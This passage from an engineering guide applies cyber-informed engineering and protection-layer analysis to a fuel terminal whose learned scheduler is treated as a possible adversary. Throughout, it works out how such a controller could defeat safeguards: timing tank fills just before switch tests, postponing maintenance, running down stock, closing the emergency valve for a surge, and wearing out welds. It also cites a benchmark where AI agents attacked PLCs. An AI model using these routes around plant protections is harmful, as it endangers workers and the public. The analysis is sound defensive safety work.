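As in the worst-case bound, U has to cover everything the actuators can do, not only what the policy usually does. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) limits commands only by the actuators' physical limits, such as the greatest flow an inlet pipe can carry, regardless of how a bad command arose. Its examples of dangerous states are a tank over its capacity and a vessel over its pressure rating. The physical maximum can be higher than the figure on the operator's screen. For example, if a variable speed drive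 runs a pump 10% too fast, the pump gives about 10% more flow and 21% more pressure.

The worst outside conditions depend on the event. The overfill is worst when the airport takes no fuel, and the supply stop is worst on the airport's busiest day.

The robustness score used in falsification, ρ, is the smallest margin during one simulated run. The team wants the lowest ρ over every u in U and every d in D. A search result is never below this minimum, but it may be above it because the search can miss a worse run. A physical bound is either equal to the minimum or below it, so if the bound is positive, the team can rule out the event.

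Most published work on reachability assumes the controller will act to keep the plant safe, so a CCE team has to be careful when it borrows formulas or software. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call a state safe if some sequence of commands would keep the plant out of danger. That definition suits an engineer designing a controller, but when the controller is the adversary, a state is safe only if every possible sequence would keep the plant out of danger. A tank with fuel 1 cm below its rim is safe under the first definition, since the controller could close the inlet, but not under the second, since it could leave the inlet open.

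### Bounding it by hand

The simplest bounds come from asking how fast a quantity can build up. For a tank with floor area A, the mass balance is

A × dh/dt = inflow − outflow,

where h is the level. The level rises fastest with full inflow and no outflow, so at the terminal h can gain at most 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 m an hour. No clever sequence can beat that. The same balance for all three tanks together gives the fastest fall. The airport takes 3,000 m³ a day, so the total stock cannot drop by more than that.

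Conservation of energy sets a limit in the same way. The event list includes a pump that runs against a closed valve and overheats. A pump that moves 1,000 m³ an hour at 10 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure) gives the fuel about 280 kilowatts. Assume that it still puts in half of that, 140 kilowatts, when the valve is shut, and that 400 kg of fuel is trapped in and around it. Warming a kilogram of fuel by 1°C takes about 2 kilojoules, so the temperature rises by at most 140 ÷ (400 × 2) = 0.175°C a second, or about 10°C a minute. After ten minutes the fuel could be 100°C hotter. The calculation leaves out heat that escapes through the casing, so it overestimates the rise, which is safer than underestimating it.

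To find the greatest steady pressure, engineers add the maximum pressure that each source can produce to the pressure from the weight of any liquid above. This balance leaves out the momentum of fuel that is already moving, which causes the surge. If the terminal's pump can reach 13 bar at most, steady pumping will never burst a 20 bar pipe, but a surge could, so a team that checked only the steady pressure could wrongly pass the pipe. The team needs a separate balance for each thing the plant stores, including momentum.

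Lampe and Gold write in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (2025) that undesired consequences arise where three things meet: the process variable, the actuator that moves it, and the strength of whatever contains it. The team can organise its work this way by writing down all three for each event, with the actuator at its full range.

| Event | Quantity | What drives it | What contains it |
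|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overfill | Fuel level | Import pump at 1,000 m³ an hour, all into one tank | The rim, with a float switch 0.5 m below it |
| Surge rupture | Pressure in the import pipe | Emergency valve closing in 5 seconds on full flow | A pipe rated for 20 bar |
| Supply stop | Total stock | No import while the airport takes 3,000 m³ a day | Nothing |

### When a computed bound is worth the effort

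Hand calculations are enough when one actuator drives one quantity, but they start to fail when several actuators affect the same quantity or when the result depends on the timing of commands.

It helps to ask first whether the quantity settles by itself. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) shows that if a linear plant (one whose response is proportional to the push) settles when left alone, limited commands can push it only so far, however long they last. A heated room is roughly like this, because a hotter room loses heat faster. Kafash and colleagues point out that an unstable plant has no such bound. A tank accumulates liquid, which makes it neither unstable nor self-settling. Its level has no bound over unlimited time, so the useful question is how many hours it takes to reach the rim.

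For anything more complicated, there are three families of method. The most exact divides every state variable into steps and solves the problem at each grid point. According to Wang and colleagues, this becomes impractical at around six variables. With 100 steps each, six variables give a trillion points. The terminal has more than six variables, counting its three tank levels, pipe flow and valve positions. But the team can often split the problem. A surge is over in seconds, and a tank's level rises by only about 3 mm in 6 seconds, so the pipe and the tanks can be solved on separate grids.

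Another approach takes less computation. It follows a region of states forward in time, using a simple shape that is certain to contain the true set. Kafash and colleagues use ellipsoids because they could not compute the exact set. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, neither does the true set, but if it contains some, the test is inconclusive. The ellipsoid also tends to overestimate the true set by more as the calculation runs further ahead.

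The newest methods train a neural network to estimate how far each state is from danger. The estimate is approximate, so it needs a separate check. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated car with five state variables, where they could compute the right answer. The error that matters is marking an unsafe state as safe. A standard hand-built formula had a 25.5% rate of this error, while the learned estimates had rates between zero and 1.5%. On a harder car model, one training run of a learned method produced a safety rate of 94%, while the other runs reached 100%. They then checked the learned estimates by simulating a million random starting states for two seconds each, and showed with high confidence that at most 1% of the states marked safe were unsafe.

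That 1% is a bigger problem for a CCE team than for a racing car. The figure applies to states picked at random, but the controller's actions affect which states the plant enters. If its policy happens to steer the plant into the bad 1%, the plant may be in those states every night.

*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) identified 571 solar installations on Oahu, Hawaii, that were exposed to the internet and vulnerable, with a combined capacity of 41.1 megawatts. The researchers used an optimiser to find the settings for those installations that would do the most harm, subject only to the physical limits of the inverters (the devices that feed solar power into the grid) and the automatic response of the other generators. In the worst case, 18 of the 37 connection points in the grid model fell more than 10% below normal voltage, and 6 of the 89 lines were overloaded.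 This worst case could not have been worked out by hand, because the voltage at each point depends on what happens at all the others. Raymaker and colleagues had human attackers in mind, but the optimisation does not depend on who chooses the settings, so a utility could run it for a controller that manages its own inverters.

### Ranking limits by what it takes to remove them

Once the team knows what the commands could do, it can list every limit that might prevent those effects. Some of these limits are much harder to remove than others.

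| Limit | What it takes to remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation laws and inventory | Nobody can remove the law, but the inventory changes with use | A tank cannot gain fuel that no pipe delivers |
| Equipment size | Someone installs a bigger pump or pipe | The import pump delivers at most 1,000 m³ an hour |
| Non-programmable protection | Someone goes to the device with tools, or it sticks and nobody notices | A float switch |
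| Separate safety instrumented system | Someone gets access to its logic | A trip that stops a pump when its own sensor reads high pressure |
| Software limits in the same control system | Someone, or the controller itself, changes a setting | A cap on how fast a valve may move |
| The policy's learned restraint | An update, or a condition that training did not cover | A habit of never using the emergency valve for an ordinary stop |

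The ranking is an adaptation, but it fits the rule from Wright and colleagues that safeguards within an attacker's digital reach earn little or no credit. Under that rule, the team would draw the line below non-programmable protection if the adversary is a human intruder. If the adversary is a faulty scheduler with no connection to the safety instrumented system, the team might also credit that system, which is one row lower. It should not if it also assumes that someone may have tampered with the scheduler, since that person may have reached the safety system as well.

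An "engineered" limit can be physical or software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, the summary of a database of engineered controls, describes them as acting at "the physical and algorithmic levels". The algorithmic controls are software and belong with the other software in this analysis.

The same limit can belong in different rows, depending on how the plant stores it. A pump's top speed may be a field in a configuration program, which anyone with the right access can rewrite. Lampe and Gold mention drives that are configured by small physical switches on the device, so a person has to open the cabinet to change the top speed. They admit that this is not foolproof, but the controller cannot open the cabinet.

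### Three tests for each limit

A limit can be almost impossible to remove and still fail to stop the event, so for the ranking the team also asks three further questions about each limit for each event.

The team should ask whether the controller can alter the limit, and can answer most of this question from the authority map. It should also check indirect routes, such as the postponed proof test, and anything between the limit and the process, such as a motorised valve that can isolate a sensor.

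A physical limit may not hold if it depends on a state that the controller can set up beforehand. An intruder might do this on purpose. Freeman and colleagues describe an attack on a power line that first targets the overcurrent protection and then operates the equipment wrongly. A scheduler can undermine a limit without planning to, by running down a stock that everyone assumed would be there.

*Does it cover this event at this speed?* Every protective device measures something and needs time to act. For it to work,

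time to detect + time to act + time for the process to respond < time until the damage.

If the device measures the wrong quantity, the time to detect is infinite.

Limits that pass these tests can do much to prevent harm, even from a determined adversary. *PLCBench*, a 2026 benchmark, gave AI agents access to programmable logic controllers that ran physical processes and told them to cause a particular physical effect. In one set of 34 attempts that changed something relevant in the process, 25 sustained the effect for 30 seconds. In another such set, 11 of 33 did. *PLCBench* attributes the difference between access and harm to control logic, feedback, protection and the way parts of the process affect one another.

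One of its scenarios also shows a limit failing the third question. The controller's recovery logic responded to a high level by changing the inlet and the drain but left the heater as the agent had set it, so it controlled the level but not the combination of level and heat.

### The overfill

When fuel reaches a tank's float switch, it would take another 15 minutes at full flow to reach the rim. If the flow takes 60 seconds to stop after the switch cuts the pump's power, and the team pessimistically assumes full flow for that minute, another 17 m³ enters the tank. This raises the level by about 3 cm, so the fuel stops roughly 47 cm below the rim.

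The scheduler cannot alter the switch by command. It cannot use up the 15 minutes in advance, because they are the same whatever the level was that morning. It also cannot fill the gap in the minute before the flow stops, because the inflow would have to be about 15 times larger. The limit holds as long as the switch works when the fuel reaches it, which depends on the switch's failure rate.

The result depends on the pump being the only thing that drives fuel into the tank. If the supplier's depot stood on a hill about 30 m above the terminal, gravity could push fuel through the stopped pump at roughly the full rate, and the tank would overfill even though the switch worked perfectly. This does not arise here because the terminal's pipe runs over flat ground. Fuel could also run from one tank to another if the scheduler opened the right valves, but only from the higher level to the lower,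 and it would stop when the two were equal. A team at a real plant should trace every path by which fuel could enter a tank before it relies on a float switch.

### The surge

The scheduler can close the emergency valve in 5 seconds while fuel is moving at 2.2 m a second. To see what that does, follow the fuel as it stops. When the valve shuts, a pressure wave runs back along the pipe, and each stretch of fuel stops as the wave passes through it. In one second the wave travels a distance equal to its speed, so it stops a column of fuel of that length. The momentum that the column loses in that second has to equal the force on it, which is the extra pressure times the area of the pipe. The area appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

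pressure rise = density × wave speed × flow speed.

Jet fuel has a density of about 800 kg per cubic metre, and a pressure wave travels through a steel pipe full of it at roughly 1,000 m a second. A sudden change of 2.2 m a second in the flow speed therefore raises the pressure by 800 × 1,000 × 2.2 = 1.76 million pascals, or about 18 bar. The pipe normally works at 10 bar, so the total is about 28 bar, which exceeds the assumed rating of 20 bar.

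The limit fails. Engineers usually build in some margin above a pipe's rating, so a sound pipe might survive one surge of this size, but corrosion and earlier surges reduce that margin, and the team should not count on it.

The closing time matters because the pressure wave reflects off the far end of the pipe, 3 km away, and returns after 6 seconds as a drop in pressure. The emergency valve finishes closing one second before that, so the full 18 bar rise reaches the valve and the nearest 500 m of pipe. If closing takes longer than 6 seconds, the rise in bar is roughly 18 × 6 ÷ (closing time in seconds), or about 1.8 bar for an ordinary valve that takes 60 seconds.

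That last figure holds only if the flow falls steadily, but many valves cut most of the flow near the end of their travel. If nearly all the reduction came in the last 10 seconds, the rise would be about 10.6 bar and the total 20.6 bar, slightly over the rating. The team should measure the flow during a real closure instead of relying on the closing time in the data sheet.

The pipe's rating does well on only the first of the three questions, because the scheduler cannot weaken the pipe with a command. But the size of the surge depends on the flow when the valve closes, and the scheduler sets that flow. Below about 565 m³ an hour, the total pressure stays under 20 bar even with the fast valve, so the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the time of day. No device at the terminal responds to a rise in pressure, and an operator has 5 seconds to respond.

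The route also uses the emergency valve, which is a safeguard. A team that listed safeguards without asking what else they can do would have counted the valve as protection for the terminal.

Even 28 bar may not be the worst case. After a closure, the pressure at the valve swings up and down with a period of four times the pipe's length divided by the wave speed, or 12 seconds. The valve needs 5 seconds to close and presumably about as long to open, so the scheduler could open and close it in time with the swings and perhaps amplify them. Friction and the pump would affect the result. Because the peak pressure depends on this timing, a computed bound on it would be worth the money.

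### Relief paths

The pipe may have a relief valve, as many do, but the valve only helps if fuel can reach it, flow through it and discharge somewhere.

Plants often put an isolation valve beneath a relief valve so that staff can service the relief valve. If they forget to reopen the isolation valve, the relief path is blocked, and there may be no sensor to show it. If the isolation valve has a motor and the scheduler can write to it, the relief valve fails the first question even though it is purely mechanical. The outlet can have the same problem, because a relief line that discharges into a tank offers little protection if the scheduler has already filled the tank.

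An undersized relief valve is harder to notice. Engineers size each valve for a particular mishap, such as one blocked outlet, and a controller that starts several pumps together can exceed the valve's capacity. A valve can also be inadequate because it was designed for a different kind of mishap. Many pipelines, for example, have small relief valves for fuel that expands in the sun. Even if one of these opened instantly and passed 100 m³ an hour, it would take less than 2 bar off the terminal's surge, leaving about 26 bar.

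### The supply

No command can make the stock fall faster than the airport uses it, so the five days' supply in full tanks is among the top-ranked limits. It still fails the second question, because the scheduler decides how much fuel is in the tanks when the trouble starts. If the scheduler has already run them down to a fifth, only one day's supply is left.

Reaching that level takes four days without imports, and nothing at the terminal prevents it. Once someone takes over, refilling from 3,000 m³ takes about 14 hours at full inflow while the airport keeps drawing fuel. But people may need more than a day to notice and diagnose the problem, and refilling depends on an intact import pipe.

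The team should therefore write "stock at the worst moment the scheduler can arrange" next to the airport's demand and leave "five days" out of its assessment.

### Omission, sequence and wear

The terminal's safeguards are the rim, the float switch and the pipe's rating, and all of them set upper limits on level or pressure. Plants tend to be protected this way because accidents with too much fuel, heat or pressure are the ones that kill people quickly. A team that confirms that these safeguards all work has learned almost nothing about what happens when a command never arrives.

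Most protective devices stop the plant, which is the right response to an overfill but makes things worse when the harmful event is itself a stoppage. The float switches, for example, make a stoppage worse when they cut off the import.

Sequences are hard to cover because each device monitors one quantity and has no record of the earlier steps. They can also include the safety response itself. *Safety Graph* (2026) describes a planning program that looks for attack routes through a simulated chemical plant. When the model included only the computer network and the physical process, the program found no route to a reactor rupture. When the model also included what operators do after a fault, it found one. Neither the fault nor the procedure was harmful on its own, but a failed pressure sensor led the operators to start their safety checks, which brought online an engineering workstation that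 the attacker could use to continue.

A learned controller could use the same kind of step without the workstation. If the terminal's operators respond to a high-level alarm by shutting the emergency valve, the scheduler can cause a surge by filling a tank to the alarm level at full flow, without operating the valve itself. This is one reason to include effects through people in the authority map.

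The third gap is wear. A scheduler might import at 500 m³ an hour and stop each time with the emergency valve. Each stop raises the pressure by nearly 9 bar, to just under 19, which is within the pipe's rating, so any single stop would pass a check. Engineers estimate fatigue by counting pressure swings. If a weld survives N swings of a given size, each one uses up 1/N of its life. If N is 100,000, the weld would last over 270 years with one stop a day. But the scheduler could divide the airport's daily 3,000 m³ into 72 bursts of five minutes, perhaps because electricity prices change every few minutes. The weld would then last less than four years, without any pressure reading above the limit.

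The team can catch this by treating the used-up fraction of the weld's life as another variable in x. Its reachable set is tiny over an hour, but over a few years it includes a broken pipe. *Myth or Reality* (Zeller, 2010) describes a similar effect in electrical equipment, where repeated current surges shorten a transformer's life. Most engineers reasonably leave wear out of x because it hardly changes during the few seconds or hours they usually study.

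### The Aurora generator test

The best physical evidence that ordinary commands can cause damage before protection responds is the Aurora test, carried out on a 27-ton diesel generator at Idaho National Laboratory on 3 March 2007. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, which draws on records released by the Department of Homeland Security, the test took almost a year to plan and lasted three minutes. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reports that the testers repeatedly opened the circuit breaker between the generator and the grid, then closed it when the two were out of step. The repeated stress wrecked the generator.

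Opening and closing a breaker are both routine commands, but the interval between them can damage a generator. On the North American grid, the voltage completes 60 cycles a second, and a connected generator must stay in step with it. If the breaker opens for a moment, the generator's load changes, so it speeds up or slows down and falls out of step. When the breaker closes again, the grid forces the generator back into step almost instantly, and the shaft takes the force.

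Zeller, an engineer at a company that makes protective relays, puts that interval at about 15 voltage cycles, or a quarter of a second. Protective relays average their measurements and wait a little before acting so that they do not disconnect a generator over every brief disturbance. Those delays are sensible for ordinary faults, but they leave a gap in protection. Of the 14 protective functions that Zeller lists for a typical generator, ten would not operate in this situation with the usual settings. The synchronism check, which compares the generator with the grid, can respond in a twentieth of a second. But if a breaker further away opens and closes instead, the check at the generator's own breaker does not detect the problem.

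A rough calculation shows how much can happen in a quarter of a second. Let p be the power that was flowing through the breaker, as a fraction of the generator's rating. Let H be the energy stored in its rotation divided by its rated power, which comes out in seconds. After t seconds, the generator is out of step by about

90 × p × 60 × t² ÷ H degrees.

With H = 2 seconds and the generator sending its full output through the breaker, the angle after a quarter of a second is about 170 degrees, almost opposite to the grid. At a tenth of full output it is 17 degrees, slightly more than the 15 degrees a synchronism check typically allows. The output set beforehand therefore determines whether the closing is violent or mild, as the flow does in the terminal's pipe. Zeller accordingly tells owners to assess the risk at each level of power flow.

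Accounts of the test disagree about what protection was in place. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), in which the engineer Joe Weiss cites the test's designer, says that nobody hacked the relays or bypassed any protection, and that the damage came before the existing relays could act. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) says that the breaker operated without a synchronism check, on the assumption that attackers had defeated it. Both could be right if the breaker had no such check to begin with. A CCE team needs to settle whether protection at its own plant would be too slow, as in Weiss's account, or could be removed by the adversary, as in GE's, since a faster relay would help only with the first problem.

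The test does not show that such damage is easy to cause. Weiss quotes a 2019 report from the security company Dragos, which judged direct manipulation of this kind extremely difficult or impossible. Control Global disagrees, and mentions a data centre in the United States where an event of this type damaged the motors of the cooling plant. The timing is difficult for an intruder who has to send commands across a network, but less so for a controller that already operates the breakers thousands of times a year. Zeller notes that even random, repeated closings by hand could do damage. A delay on one breaker would not be enough protection, because a controller that also runs a parallel breaker could open the circuit with one and close it with the other.

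Generators can be synchronised out of phase without anyone intending it. *A Tale of Two Out of Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes how this happened at the Canadian utility while engineers were bringing equipment into service. After a switching operation, one generating unit tripped, and the crew investigated that unit and found a mistake in its governor code. Another unit, G3, had neither tripped nor raised an unusual alarm. The crew attributed the disturbance to a breaker closing at a slightly wrong angle and did not consider that it might have closed fully out of step. On the evening of 7 December 2021, they went on to another test, which included synchronising G3 again.

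## Estimating how often the remaining protection would fail

A float switch can fail without anyone noticing, so the team needs to estimate how often the scheduler would fill a tank whose switch had already failed.

### Layer of protection analysis

Safety engineers usually make such estimates with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety and several companies, including Dow, developed in the 1990s. They choose one accident and one initiating event that could lead to it, and estimate how many times a year the initiating event happens. They then give each protection layer a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it. The estimate is

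accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Multiplying like this is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event.

British fuel terminals have used the method widely since December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield terminal and the vapour exploded. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a similar accident at an imaginary terminal. Staff fill a tank 50 times a year and open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 attempts, so this error alone starts 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 potential overfills a year. Chambers adds up every credible cause, because counting only the worst one underestimates the total. The calculation for the terminal below covers only control system failure, so a real study would add operator errors and stuck valves.

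### How much credit the control system can earn

The main standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The first edition, IEC (2003), limits what engineers may claim for an ordinary control system. If a failure of the control system starts the accident, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour. This is about 0.09 failures a year, which most companies round to 0.1. If the control system also serves as a protection layer, engineers may only credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of less than 10.

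The current edition, from 2016, allows a factor of exactly 10. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, explains its clauses in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. Engineers may count only one protection layer that runs through the control system if that system caused the problem, and two if something else did. A standby controller that takes over when the main one fails does not count as independent, because the two share parts and software.

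Marszal thinks 0.1 dangerous failures per loop per year is pessimistic for ordinary equipment, because a plant with 100 control loops would have about ten a year. But staff can put a loop into manual without a formal change procedure, and the figure also has to cover such mistakes. Engineers who want to claim a better rate have to design the loop to the standard and prove that it achieves that rate.

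The limit on the failure rate is meant to prevent optimistic estimates for ordinary control loops. It does not give a learned controller's failure rate, and a team could comply with the clause by writing 0.1 for a scheduler that fills a tank up to its level switch every night.

### The conventional answer for the terminal

Suppose the control system fails in a way that would overfill a tank 0.1 times a year, and that the operators miss or mishandle the high-level alarm one time in ten. The float switch has a PFD of 0.01. The estimate is then

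0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one overfill in 10,000 years.

If a device fails silently at a rate L and staff test it every T years, its average PFD is about L × T ÷ 2, because a device that fails between tests stays broken for half the interval on average. For the switch, L = 0.02 a year and a yearly test give 0.01. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), limits the formula to devices that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands per proof test.

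The alarm's figure of 0.1 is already generous. If the alarm and the scheduler read the same gauge and it sticks low, both get a false reading, and the alarm does not sound as the tank overflows. This happened at Buncefield, where a separate high-level switch was also in the wrong position. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that the gauge had stuck so often that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks. AIChE's *Examples of Active IPLs*, a table from the Center for Chemical Process Safety's book on LOPA, gives a control system credit only if it has no connection with the initiating event. To keep the 0.1, the terminal needs an alarm with its own level sensor.

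### What the new assumption removes

A separate sensor does not make the alarm independent if the scheduler can change the alarm's threshold or message priority. The authority map shows that it can change both, so the team should give the alarm no credit. Even with the old initiating rate, the estimate then rises tenfold, to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

The team also has to discard the initiating rate of 0.1 a year, because it describes control equipment that fails by chance, and the team cannot determine from any record of past failures whether its policy has a systematic fault.

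exida's *Unverified SIF Demand Rates Impact Mitigated Risk Predictions* raises a similar problem for ordinary plants, where engineers predict the demand rate before the plant runs and have no means of checking it. If the real rate is higher, the accident rate can exceed the tolerable limit by nearly ten times even though the protective device meets its target.

Engineers sometimes multiply by further probabilities, such as the chance of calm weather or of someone being nearby. These need the same check. The British industry guidance after Buncefield, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, notes that a vapour cloud like Buncefield's seems to need a light wind and stable air. The relevant stable conditions occur between four in the afternoon and eight in the morning. Jet fuel gives off much less vapour than petrol, so such a cloud is less likely at this terminal. But a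 scheduler that pumps when electricity is cheap will probably do much of its pumping at night, and the average chance of such weather over the whole day would then understate the danger.

### The accident rate under repeated demands

Let D be the number of times a year that the scheduler fills a tank to its float switch. Multiplying D by the average PFD gives a reasonable accident rate when D is small, but an impossible one when D is large. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* describes a device that fails once in 25 years and is tested yearly, so its PFD is 0.02. With 100 demands a year, the product is two accidents a year, but an accident requires the device to have failed, and it fails only once in 25 years.

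A better formula follows the switch through one interval between tests.

1. In a short time ds, the chance that the switch fails silently is about L ds.
2. If it fails at time s, it stays broken until the next test, T − s later.
3. If demands arrive at random at rate D, the chance that at least one arrives in that time is 1 − exp(−D(T − s)).
4. The expected number of accidents in the interval is the integral of L × [1 − exp(−D(T − s))] from s = 0 to s = T, which is L × [T − (1 − exp(−DT)) ÷ D].

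Dividing by T gives the accident rate per year:

accident rate = L × [1 − (1 − exp(−DT)) ÷ (DT)].

For small D, the rate is close to the conventional product, D × L × T ÷ 2. For large D, the bracket approaches 1 and the rate approaches L. The results below are for the terminal's switch, with L = 0.02 a year and T = 1 year.

| Demands a year | Conventional product | Accident rate from the formula | Average time between accidents |
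|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 | About 140 years |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 | About 56 years |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0198 | About 51 years |

A persistent scheduler therefore raises the accident rate to the switch's failure rate, about 200 times the conventional estimate. Each figure is for one tank, so if the scheduler does this to all three, the terminal's accident rate is nearly 0.06 a year.

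King uses a simpler approximation, L × [1 − exp(−DT ÷ 2)], from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. It gives 0.0079 instead of 0.0074 at one demand a year and is never more than about 15% above the formula used here. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* also provides a single expression for all demand rates, so analysts don't have to choose between a "low demand" and a "high demand" method.

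King points out that when demands are frequent, engineers can ignore both their frequency and any safeguards that act before the device. This is a second reason to give the alarm no credit. Even if the alarm were completely trustworthy and the operators stopped nine out of ten fillings in time, cutting demands on the switch from 100 a year to 10, the accident rate would fall only from 0.0198 to 0.018.

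More frequent tests help little unless they are more frequent than the demands. At one demand a year, monthly tests would cut the accident rate from 0.0074 to about 0.0008. At 100 demands a year, they would cut it only to 0.0176. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, reach a similar result for a pressure-relief function on a flare system. With 20 demands a year, the function needs about 36 proof tests a year to meet its target, and it would need 359 to meet a target ten times stricter. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic and expect it to wear out the equipment.

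### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that failures occur at random and at a constant rate, and it ignores the small chance that the switch fails twice between tests. With L × T = 0.02, these simplifications matter very little. The formula also assumes that every proof test finds any fault, that staff repair it at once, and that they repair the switch after an accident.

The assumed test interval T is less reliable, because the scheduler influences the maintenance dates. If the scheduler kept postponing the test until five years had passed, the accident rate at 0.1 demands a year would rise from 0.001 to about 0.004. At 100 demands a year the delay would hardly matter, because the accident rate is already close to its maximum.

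The derivation also assumes that demands arrive at random times. If the scheduler filled a tank to its switch only once a year, on the night before the test, the switch would have had almost a year to fail. The chance of an overfill would be 1 − exp(−0.02), or about 0.0198, the same as with 100 random demands. This requires no information about whether the switch works, only the date of the test, which the scheduler helps to set.

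The controller's timing cannot push the long-run accident rate above L, because each accident needs a new failure. But L itself might rise, because a switch chosen for rare emergencies may wear out faster if it cuts the pump's power twice a week. The team should ask the manufacturer how many operations the switch and the pump's contactor can withstand.

### Adding a second switch

Suppose each tank has two independent switches of the same quality, and staff test both on the same day. Under constant demand, the tank overflows as soon as both have failed. The chance that a given switch fails between tests is about L × T, so the chance that both do is (L × T)². Dividing by T gives

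accident rate = L² × T = 0.02² × 1 = 0.0004 a year,

which is 50 times better than a single switch. Testing now helps even against a persistent controller, and tests every six months would halve the rate to 0.0002.

Mounting one switch slightly above the other would achieve the same reduction without extra tests. If the lower switch fails, the next demand trips the upper one, so staff learn that the lower one needs repair. When both switches fail between tests, an overfill then happens only if the upper one fails first, which is half of the cases. However, someone has to record which switch stopped the pump.

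These figures depend heavily on the two switches failing independently. If one failure in ten disables both at once, perhaps because the same technician reassembled them wrongly, those shared failures alone cause 0.002 accidents a year, five times the 0.0004. IEC requires engineers to assess such shared causes. The British guidance explicitly bars a layer meant to stop an overflow from relying on a pump or valve that another layer already uses. Two float switches that open the same contactor therefore count as one layer, because neither can cut the power if the contactor welds shut. The second switch should cut the power at a different point. It should not close the emergency valve, since that could burst the pipe.

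### Trips as warnings

Each demand on a working switch causes a visible trip, so at 100 demands a year operators would see one every three or four days. A single switch would trip around 5,000 times on average, over about 50 years, before it allowed its first overfill. Ordinary LOPA does not use this information, because the initiating event is supposed to be rare.

If the company takes the scheduler out of service after one unexplained trip, the scheduler can make only one demand on the switch, and an overfill happens only if the switch has already failed by then. The chance of that is about 1% if the demand comes at a random time and 2% if it comes just before a test. Without this rule, the chance that a persistent scheduler causes at least one overfill over ten years is 1 − exp(−0.198), or about 18%.

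The rule gives the probability of an accident each time the scheduler goes into service, instead of the number of accidents a year. If managers reinstate the scheduler four times without correcting the fault, it has five chances to cause an accident, for a total probability of about 5%. If the same policy runs ten terminals and snow leads it to fill a tank to its switch at every terminal on the same day, the probability that at least one tank overflows is nearly 10%, because no earlier trip could have warned the company.

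The calculation also fails if the controller can find out that a switch is broken. A scheduler that reads the maintenance records might learn that a switch is overdue for repair and fill its tank without first causing a warning trip. The controller must not have access to the trip record either, and someone has to apply the rule strictly, because staff who see a trip every few days can easily start treating each one as explained.

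### The dispute over likelihood

The developers of CCE distrust numbers like these when someone causes the failure deliberately. *Restoring Trust*, a chapter of *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, quotes two of the laboratory's engineers, Bob Anderson and Joseph Price, on probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes LOPA. Such assessments start from equipment failures and human errors, but an attacker misuses the normal functions of a trusted system. An intelligent attacker can also change the probability of an event that analysts judged very unlikely. Chuck Forshee, another engineer at the laboratory, reports that safety analysts resist when CCE teams ask them to include hackers in their fault trees.

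Safety engineers have good reason to keep failure frequencies in the analysis, because they have to choose between designs. CCE counts a float switch as a protection, but a team that recorded only "protected" for both a tank with one switch and a tank with two independent switches would miss the difference between them. With a persistent scheduler, the first tank overflows about once in 50 years and the second about once in 2,500.

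Security PHA Review, a method Marszal helped develop, avoids frequencies in a different way. As he explains in another Kenexis episode, engineers go through the plant's hazard study and ask whether an attacker could cause each initiating event and defeat every safeguard by digital means. If so, the severity of the consequence determines the protection the scenario needs. If one safeguard is purely mechanical, they can largely set the scenario aside. This is reasonable for an intruder who gets one attempt, since the terminal's float switch would stop about 99 attempts in 100, but it is too lenient for a scheduler that keeps trying. Engineers using the method would still set the terminal's overfill aside because of that one switch.

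Much of the disagreement goes away if the team separates the controller's behaviour from the equipment's. The switch fails at random, and reliability figures describe such failures well. Nobody can estimate the initiating rate, but the team can assume the worst about it and still use L and T, provided that the controller cannot affect them.

The result is a conditional frequency. The figure of 0.02 a year means that if the scheduler keeps filling the tank to its switch, an overfill will happen about once in 50 years on average. It is not a forecast that the terminal will overflow once in 50 years, because it leaves out the chance that the scheduler behaves this way at all. Let q be that chance. The overall rate for one tank is then

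q × 0.02 + (1 − q) × 0.0001.

Nobody can measure q, but the team can use the expression to see how much it relies on the scheduler's good behaviour. Suppose the company will accept one overfill per tank in 1,000 years. With one switch, it meets that target only if q is below about 4.5%, which it would struggle to justify. With two independent switches, the rate is 0.0004 per year even if q = 1, so the company meets its target without trusting the scheduler, as long as shared failures add no more than 0.0006.

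The conditional figure applies only to the behaviour the team assumed, not to a human intruder who walks up to the tank and jams the switch or to an overfill that starts with an operator's mistake.

It also depends on L, which the terminal cannot check from its own records. At a rate of 0.02, three switches tested yearly would produce about one failure in 17 years, far too few to confirm that rate. If the true rate were 0.05, the accident rate under constant demand would be 0.05 a year with one switch and about 0.0025 with two. The second switch would still cut the accident rate by a factor of 20 instead of 50, but the tank would no longer meet the company's target.

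## Choosing protections and keeping the analysis valid

The terminal's team has now found that the overfill rate depends on one float switch, that a single valve closure could burst a pipe, and that the scheduler can run down the fuel stock. In CCE's fourth phase, the team decides what to change.

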